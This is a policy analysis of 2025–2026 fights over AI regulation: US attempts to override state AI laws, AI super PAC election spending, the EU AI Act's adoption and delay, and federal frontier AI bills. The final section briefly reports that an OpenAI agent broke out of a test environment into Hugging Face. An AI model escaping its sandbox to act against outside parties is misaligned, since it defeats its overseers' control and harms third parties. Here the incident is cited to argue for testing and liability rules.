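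### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One clause would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years and put no federal rules in their place. Republicans were using reconciliation to avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold, but a ban on state laws by itself would probably have violated the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted part of a new $500 million broadband fund would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the Byrd rule, accepted this version.

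Cruz no longer needed 60 senators, but he could lose only three of the 53 Republicans if every Democrat opposed him. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee both objected. Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that bans imitating musicians' voices without permission. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop the clause, as did 40 attorneys general from both parties. The industry was not united, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed the clause.

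State AI laws protect a large and scattered public, so Olson's theory would predict that opponents of a moratorium will organize badly. But governors and attorneys general are few, already have staff and lawyers, and want to keep their own powers. They could lobby Republican senators on behalf of people who would never have organized themselves.

On June 29 Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws that protect children or performers, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics said companies could use this condition to challenge the exempted laws, and Blackburn withdrew her support the next day. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

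Senators disliked the moratorium less than the vote to remove it suggests. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating it, but even Cruz voted to remove his own provision, because it was going to lose anyway and its supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. A few more Republican votes would probably have saved it.

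### The defense bill

Republican leaders next tried to use a must-pass bill. Alvarez (2025) writes in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that reports of a plan to use the annual defense bill appeared on November 17, 2025, and that Trump backed an override on social media the next day. Majority Leader Steve Scalise was promoting the idea in the House, according to StateScoop.

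About two weeks later the leaders gave up on putting the override in the defense bill. Scalise told reporters that supporters were "looking at other places" to pass it (Belanger, 2025, *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*). Democrats had again helped block the measure, but some Republicans also refused to include it in the defense bill. Republican governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas spoke against it too. *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (Axios, 2025) called this the White House's second major defeat in Congress on AI policy that year.

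Banks had used the same method successfully in 2014, when they attached the repeal of a Dodd–Frank provision to a spending bill. Legislators find it hard to vote against a must-pass bill, but this helps only the provisions already in the text. The negotiators who write the bill can refuse an addition that might lose them votes, so they are also a veto point. The banks' repeal had already won 292 votes in the House as a separate bill, whereas the AI override had just lost by 98 votes in the Senate, so negotiators had good reason to keep the override out.

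### An executive order instead of a law

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It kept the plan from an earlier draft, which IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* had described. The Justice Department would set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department would help it choose targets. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law overrides state laws on deception. The order also required the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome.

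The funding threat resembled the condition Cruz had written into the budget bill, which Congress had since rejected. Congress sets the conditions on federal money to states, so a state that lost its share could argue in court that the president had invented a new one.

The task force also had a difficult job, because a president can't cancel a state law by order. Government lawyers must persuade a judge that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, and no federal statute sets rules for frontier AI. They could argue that a state law burdens trade between states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. They could also argue that forcing companies to publish safety plans violates free speech. Either way, they would have to win against each state separately, and every loss would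 help the next state defend its law.

A year later, the order had removed none of the three frontier AI laws. California's took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order and was still in force in November 2026. Governor Hochul signed New York's eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law the following May. The threat may have discouraged legislators in other states from writing bills, but there is no record of the bills they decided not to write.

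The order also acknowledged that a lasting override would need Congress. It directed two White House advisers to prepare a federal bill that would not override state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI, according to DC Journal.

### Offering federal rules in exchange

The proposal the White House published in March 2026 would have overridden state laws on developers' liability, shielded developers from lawsuits and created no new regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the technology industry praised the plan but that a lack of consensus in Congress could doom it. House leaders hoped to attach an override to a package of child safety bills that Democrats might support, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* (2026). This effort did not produce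 a law either.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered more in return for preemption. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft included federal rules much like those in California, New York and Illinois, covering developers with more than $500 million in revenue. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules.

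Parts of the draft were stricter than the state laws it would have replaced. Companies would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day, while California's law allows $1 million per violation. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), they would also have needed an audit every six months, twice as often as Illinois requires.

AI safety groups opposed the override anyway. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. His group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risks but thought it offered too little to justify blocking state laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within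 hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry groups too.

The three-year sunset clause was a real concession, since states would have regained their authority unless Congress renewed the override. But three years is a long time in AI, and safety groups could keep the existing state laws without a deal. They had little reason to accept one unless they thought a worse one would otherwise pass, which seemed unlikely after three failed attempts.

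By September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bigger exchange, according to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would override state AI laws, require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

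Thune needed at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes, which helps explain why a Republican leader was considering a power that even SB 1047 would not have given a state agency. The negotiators disagreed about who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and the main frontier AI bills before Congress in early December left stronger state laws standing. Nobody had voted down the September plan, but any 41 senators who thought it a bad exchange could have blocked it.

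### The Fairshake model

As these attempts failed, the industry also tried to change who sat in Congress. It copied Fairshake, a network of super PACs built by cryptocurrency companies. Fairshake raised a very large sum, gave fairly small amounts to likely winners in both parties, and spent heavily against a few opponents. Its ads rarely mentioned cryptocurrency because few voters cared about it.

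Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee. When he lost, Fairshake took the credit. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts the network's spending that year at $200 million and notes that Congress later passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. Some Democrats may have voted for that law because they feared losing their seats as Brown did. But voters also elected a president who supported the crypto industry, so we can't credit the law entirely to Fairshake.

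Win rates are a poor measure of what this money achieves. Fairshake said its candidates won 86 of its 93 races in 2026. The technology writer Molly White (2026) sorted the races by how close forecasters expected them to be in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. She found that the network won all 74 races in which it had backed a favorite but only ten of the 18 competitive races. About half of the network's $154.5 million went to the losing side. Brown ran again that year and won, despite $64 million of cryptocurrency money against him.

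### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, a network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 and shares a strategist with Fairshake. It has an arm for each party and supports a single national framework for AI. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network's super PACs raised $80.8 million, according to *Leading the Future*, a page of White's spending tracker at Citation Needed, so these four people supplied about 93 percent. Olson would have expected a group this small to organize easily.

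The network doesn't oppose every rule. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto told CNBC that it supported the version of New York's RAISE Act that became law. But the director of its advocacy arm, Build American AI, told TechCrunch (*The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*) that Congress should override state laws even without new federal protections, because existing laws on fraud and product liability could deal with harms.

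Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants stricter rules and also has an arm for each party. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's parent nonprofit in February 2026, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. That condition has limited effect if the gift frees other donations for campaigning. Carson told CNBC he would accept an override of state laws as part of a comprehensive federal law.

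Both networks serve commercial interests as well as policy views. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics have suggested Anthropic promotes rules that would help its own business. White told WYSU that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI did not donate to Leading the Future, and Carson says it distanced itself from the network in the summer of 2026.

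### What the totals count

The largest figures in the news are sums that groups say they have raised or will spend. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Official filings show that the group's lead super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Part of the gap is probably money held by Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Nonprofits can also run ads about a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, these ads don't have to appear in election filings if they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

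Spending totals differ because they cover different groups and dates. The widest count of AI super PACs is from White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) covers only the two main networks and gives a separate figure for the primaries. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (Tech Oversight Project, 2026) includes other groups with ties to technology executives, and *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) adds cryptocurrency money.

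| Source | Spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC | At least $44 million | Leading the Future and Public First, 40 candidates, to the end of June |
| Sledge | $50.7 million | The same two networks, primaries only |
| Tech Oversight Project | More than $54 million | 17 groups, to June 12 |
| Citation Needed | $37.6 million | Leading the Future alone, 50 races, whole election cycle |
| Stan | $79 million | All AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, whole cycle |
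| White | $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency groups together, whole cycle |

These are federal races only. Meta put $65 million into state elections (Chenoweth 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). State races deserve more attention than they get, because state legislators wrote the disputed laws and a state campaign costs far less than one for Congress.

### The race in New York's 12th District

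Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress in a heavily Democratic Manhattan district. In November 2025 the network promised to stop him and to oppose other politicians who pursued similar laws.

Its Democratic arm spent $8.16 million against him, as Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows. Groups that wanted stricter AI rules spent more than twice as much to help him, a total of $19 million according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). Estimates of Public First's share range from about $12 million to $15 million.

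Bores came a close second among five candidates in the June primary, losing to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. The attack may have caused his defeat, but Rogelberg reports that observers had expected Lasher to win, and Lasher had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg.

Leading the Future gained little in policy from the result. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and on election night he said he would not take his cues from either AI company. He also supports a moratorium on data centers, which Bores did not support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

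Supporters of regulation also failed to get the result they had paid for. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to show it could elect a prominent champion of AI regulation. By then, groups supporting regulation had spent nearly $28 million across the country, compared with $22 million by groups that wanted lighter rules. The supporters of regulation still lost their most expensive race, which fits Baumgartner's finding that outspending an opponent does little to predict success.

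### The November elections

Most of the candidates these networks supported in primaries won. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 had won, one had lost and two were waiting for their elections. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and its only loss was Bores. Both networks often backed candidates who were already favored to win, so these records are weak evidence of their influence.

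The two networks then mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, largely in safe seats. The biggest exception was the South Carolina Senate race, where its super PACs spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, to help the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," won the race.

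Republicans backed by AI groups also lost Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. In North Carolina's 1st District, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. The Guardrails Alliance, which favors stronger rules, then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and she lost. In Colorado's 8th District, Democrat Manny Rutinel, who campaigned for AI regulation, defeated the incumbent, Gabe Evans. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans, and another group spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in the primary.

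The party each group backed explains much of its record in these results. Democrats won control of both chambers, and half of Leading the Future's spending supported Republicans. Most of the Republicans Public First supported in close races also lost. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 in a primary on a Republican who then lost to the Democratic incumbent. The results therefore don't show that AI money repelled voters.

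The change of party control matters more for an override than any single race. From January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers, so Republicans will normally need their agreement even to hold a vote on an override. Republicans could not pass one when they controlled both chambers.

### What voters thought about AI

Voters were wary of AI in 2026, but most had other priorities. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 percent of voters said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded in July that candidates were not winning or losing on AI alone.

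The super PACs also seem to doubt that their position is popular, since they would presumably advertise it if they thought it was. The Texas Tribune (2026) described an advertisement by Leading the Future's Republican arm that called a congressional candidate a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI. Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries mostly promised to fight Trump.

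Data centers made AI a local issue because people worried about their electricity bills and about what would be built nearby. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape several important races.

The polls are only indirectly relevant to an override. A voter can want more regulation and still prefer one national law to 50 state laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium in July 2025, well before AI became a prominent election issue. Public opinion probably helped by letting Republican governors and senators oppose a Republican president and defend their states' laws without worrying that many voters at home wanted those laws gone.

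### Whether the money deterred legislators

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly meant as a signal to other politicians. A threat can be much cheaper than fighting every bill. If an $8 million campaign against Bores persuaded 100 legislators not to sponsor strict AI laws, it cost $80,000 per legislator. The campaign would then be worth the money even if Lasher voted as Bores would have.

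The threat looked weaker after June. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, as saying that Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians did not seem to fear. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but someone familiar with the network's strategy also told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in this way. The spending records are consistent with this, because essentially all of the money the network spent against anyone during the cycle went toward opposing Bores. Legislators also saw that a sponsor under attack could attract $19 million in support.

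Kovacevich thought Carson and his allies were trying to explain away an embarrassing loss. Bores did lose, and few state legislators could count on $19 million if the industry opposed them. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who supports AI rules, won on the same day. It described candidates who wanted AI safety rules as "far from silenced".

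Illinois seems to offer the best evidence against deterrence, though legislators there may have risked little. Its House passed the state's AI safety law with no votes against it six months after Leading the Future threatened legislators across the country, but the law resembled the final RAISE Act, which the network supported. Leading the Future had aimed its threat at people who wanted what Bores first proposed, including a ban on releasing dangerous models. None of the three states has enacted such a ban, but this doesn't show that the election money frightened anyone, because governors had already forced the ban out of the bills in California and New York. A clearer test will come in 2027, when state legislators decide whether to propose it again.

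## The European Union's AI Act: adoption, then delay

The European Union's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since August 2024, already sets binding rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy, which have almost half the EU's population, tried to replace those rules with codes of conduct and failed. Companies then campaigned to postpone the Act. In 2026 the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the rules for the models in place.

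### Who can stop an EU law

The Commission, which proposes nearly all EU laws, is the first veto point. The Parliament and national governments can ask it for a proposal, but it can decline. It can also withdraw its proposals. In 2025 it withdrew one on liability for harm caused by AI because it expected no agreement.

The Parliament and the Council must then both approve a proposal. The Parliament normally decides by a majority of the votes cast. In the Council, where ministers represent the 27 national governments, most laws need a qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, this means at least 15 states voting in favor, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so supporters have to find yes votes, as they do for cloture in the US Senate.

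Opponents can block a law in the Council in two ways. One is to win over 13 states, which leaves only 14 in favor. The 13 smallest would be enough, although they have only about a tenth of the EU's population. The other is to win over at least four states that together have more than 35 percent of the population. Germany has about 19 percent, France 15 percent and Italy 13 percent. Together they have 47 percent, but they still need a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta.

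Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission usually settle the text of an EU law in private meetings called trilogues, and the Parliament and the Council then vote on the result. The EU has no filibuster or presidential veto, but opponents who lose the vote can still challenge the law in the EU's Court of Justice.

### The dispute over general-purpose models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The proposal regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and border control, and left most others alone. General-purpose models, often called foundation models at the time, fit this scheme poorly because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants.

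After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Parliament's two lead negotiators suggested treating systems like it as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all. In June 2023 the Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models. Developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Those whose models generated text or images would also have to summarize the copyrighted material used in training.

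American companies wanted the law to regulate uses of AI and leave the models mostly unregulated. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes position papers the companies sent to governments. Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when someone used them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Both opposed the copyright summary. Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles.

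Two European start-ups had better access to the governments that mattered most. Mistral, a French company only months old, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the German company Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. It too argued for regulating applications instead of models.

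On November 18, 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper on foundation models. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that they wanted a code of conduct, with penalties only after repeated breaches. The three governments did not want to hold back companies that might compete with OpenAI and Google. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) quotes a Parliament official calling the paper "a declaration of war". The Parliament replied that exempting the most powerful models would leave the whole burden on smaller companies that built products with them.

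Industry met officials far more often than anyone else. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI for 2023 by the autumn. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. Members of the Parliament reported 277 meetings, 185 of them with industry. The technology sector's declared lobbying budgets rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023, but companies don't have to disclose how much they spend on each law.

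These numbers don't show who changed the text, and studies of other EU laws have found that business does no better overall than citizen groups. The deal that negotiators reached in December 2023 was a compromise. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold.

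Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for large technology companies, since most of the duties the Parliament had wanted were gone and only GPT-4 then exceeded the threshold. Mistral's chief executive said the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". But the three governments did not get what they had asked for, which was no binding rules on models at all. Many more models have also passed the threshold since, because developers now use far more computing power.

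### How the blocking minority fell apart

France still hoped to reopen the deal in January 2024. It needed Germany, Italy and a fourth state, and Austria was a possible partner. PYMNTS's *EU Member Countries Unanimously Approve Groundbreaking Artificial Intelligence Act Amid Controversy* noted that the four countries together could have derailed the Act. But Austria's complaint was about data protection, so winning its support might have required concessions other than the ones France wanted.

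Germany gave way first. Its digital minister, Volker Wissing, opposed the Act, but Bertuzzi (2024) reports that his coalition partners did not support him. He dropped his objections after asking the Commission to clarify how the Act would treat medical devices, according to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*. Without Germany, the other three had about 30 percent of the EU's population. To block the Act, they would have needed Poland, two or more smaller states, or Spain, which had brokered the deal.

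Italy had no leading AI start-up to protect and was chairing the G7, where AI was a main topic, so it decided not to oppose the Act. France's economy ministry disliked the rules on models, but its culture ministry wanted the copyright provisions and its interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for police.

Belgium, which chaired the Council from January, presented the text to governments as take-it-or-leave-it and refused French requests to postpone the vote. Bertuzzi writes that Belgium kept to a tight schedule partly to limit last-minute lobbying. The schedule left opponents little time to use the last mover's advantage.

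Governments that wanted to change only one chapter would also have had to risk losing the whole Act, a few months before the European elections of June 2024. The ambassadors of all 27 member states approved it on February 2. Parliament adopted it in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs formally adopt the EU AI Act*. Ministers gave final approval in May.

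### A code that companies could refuse

The Act states its duties for general-purpose models in broad terms and leaves the details to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on their drafts. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) describes a report that accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the code. The US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The final version came out in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline.

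Signing the code is voluntary, and 26 companies had done so by August 1, according to Euronews (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the European Commission's list of signatories.

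The code resembled what France, Germany and Italy had asked for in 2023, except that it was now backed by a law. A company that refused to sign still had to obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines. That probably explains why most large Western developers signed a document that many of them had tried to weaken.

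### The campaign to stop the clock

Other companies tried to postpone the Act itself. In July 2025 more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on it. BeBeez lists Mercedes-Benz, Siemens Energy and the founders of Mistral among the signatories, and reports that dozens of start-ups had made a similar appeal days earlier. The Commission at first said there would be no pause.

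Four months later, on November 19, the European Commission proposed a delay in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that companies had the technical standards they needed, and no later than December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

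The Parliament adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position replaced the flexible start with fixed dates, which gave companies certainty and meant that nobody could ask for more time by arguing that the standards weren't ready. It also ruled out an earlier start if the standards were finished ahead of time, because the fixed dates were the latest in the Commission's plan.

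Negotiators reached a deal on May 7. The Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

| Rule | Original start | Start under the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
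| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

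The law also made permanent changes. It moved AI in machinery to separate product rules and softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. But it strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office is now the main supervisor of most products that a company builds on its own model. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties.

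### Why the Act's defenders did not block the delay

Once the Act was law, its critics had to get new legislation passed to change it, while its defenders only had to block that legislation. American developers were in the critics' position when they asked Congress to override state AI laws. Those attempts failed, but the Omnibus passed in eight months.

The Commission's change of mind was decisive because only it could start the process, so companies had good reason to concentrate on persuading it. Cierra, an AI company, cites two campaign groups' calculation that the digital industry's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels grew from €113 million to €151 million in two years. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on lobbying in 2025. The Commission was also under pressure from European manufacturers and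 from governments worried about slow economic growth, so we can't attribute its change of mind to the digital industry's lobbying alone.

The approaching deadline worked against the defenders. If they had blocked the Omnibus, the high-risk rules would have applied on August 2, 2026, as they had originally wanted. But the standards were late, and many governments had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. By March, seven months after the due date, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission whom to contact about enforcement, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Yicai. Anyone who insisted on the original date would have shared the blame for the resulting confusion.

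Defenders could also use the deadline, because companies needed a deal before August. The final law contains several provisions that companies had not campaigned for, such as the ban on "nudifier" apps and the AI Office's new powers.

### Whether the delay was justified

The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and open to human oversight, among other things. Technical standards are supposed to turn these requirements into tests that engineers can carry out. Without them, a company that makes software for sorting job applications can't be sure what it has to do, and might pay for changes that the standards later make unnecessary. Small companies suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. The 2026 law attributes the delay to the missing standards and authorities. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says work on the standards is continuing.

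This is a good argument for some delay, but the people responsible for the preparations were partly to blame. The Commission could have written its own specifications when the standards ran late, and governments could have set up their authorities on time. If missed deadlines justify later ones, those who dislike a rule have less reason to help prepare for it. A participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies led much of it because few other groups could spare the staff. We have no evidence that companies slowed the work on purpose, and committees that work by consensus are often slow.

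Critics also complain that the Commission proposed the changes without a full assessment of their effects, and that the proposals closely matched what technology companies had asked for. From the opposite side, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give the EU more time.

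Some systems will remain exempt even after the delayed high-risk rules start. The rules don't apply to a system already on the market by then, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same model are exempt too. A hiring program that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules for years, although the original Act would have covered it from its first day on sale. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030, regardless of their age.

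The arguments for delay did not apply to general-purpose models. Their developers already had the code of practice, the duties had applied since August 2025, and most of the large companies had started to comply. Postponing the duties would have saved them little.

### What the AI Office can now enforce

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers of general-purpose models for ignoring their duties. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to fix a problem and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore have to pay €600 million. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until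 August 2027 to comply.

The office has few people to do this work. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). It also has to rely on companies to report what goes wrong. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

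The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had reported criticism within the EU that enforcement was too slow and had too few resources. Companies that failed to keep these duties out of the Act may still benefit if the office is too understaffed to enforce them, and understaffing requires no vote in the Parliament or the Council.

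## US federal rules for frontier AI: bills in Congress and agreements with the White House

EU law lets the AI Office inspect and fine developers of frontier models. No US federal agency has comparable legal powers. Three bills in Congress would let the government evaluate the most capable models and block dangerous ones, but none had passed by early December 2026. In the previous six months, without any new law, the Trump administration had made one company withdraw two models and persuaded six companies to promise to hire outside auditors.

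### Three bills with one basic design

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block a dangerous one, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan and Schiff are Democrats. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

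| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | No binding federal standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Needs approval in advance | Must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block it |
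| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer couldn't release an advanced model until the government approved it, so a slow regulator would keep models off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to step in to stop a release, so a slow regulator would let models through. Developers would therefore have a reason to want a well-staffed regulator under the MONITOR Act, but might gain from an understaffed one under the FRONTIER Act. Requiring advance approval could hold back useful and harmless models, and small developers are least able to withstand the delay.

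The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test a model both before its developer uses it internally and before release. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so testing only before release could miss a similar incident. Private verifiers might be quicker to set up than a government testing staff. But if developers choose and pay them, they will have a reason to please those developers, as credit rating agencies did with their clients before 2008.

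The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule to seek damages from OpenAI. Injured companies could sue even if the commerce secretary didn't want to enforce the law, so this part of the bill depends less on who is president. The sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also includes civil penalties for violations.

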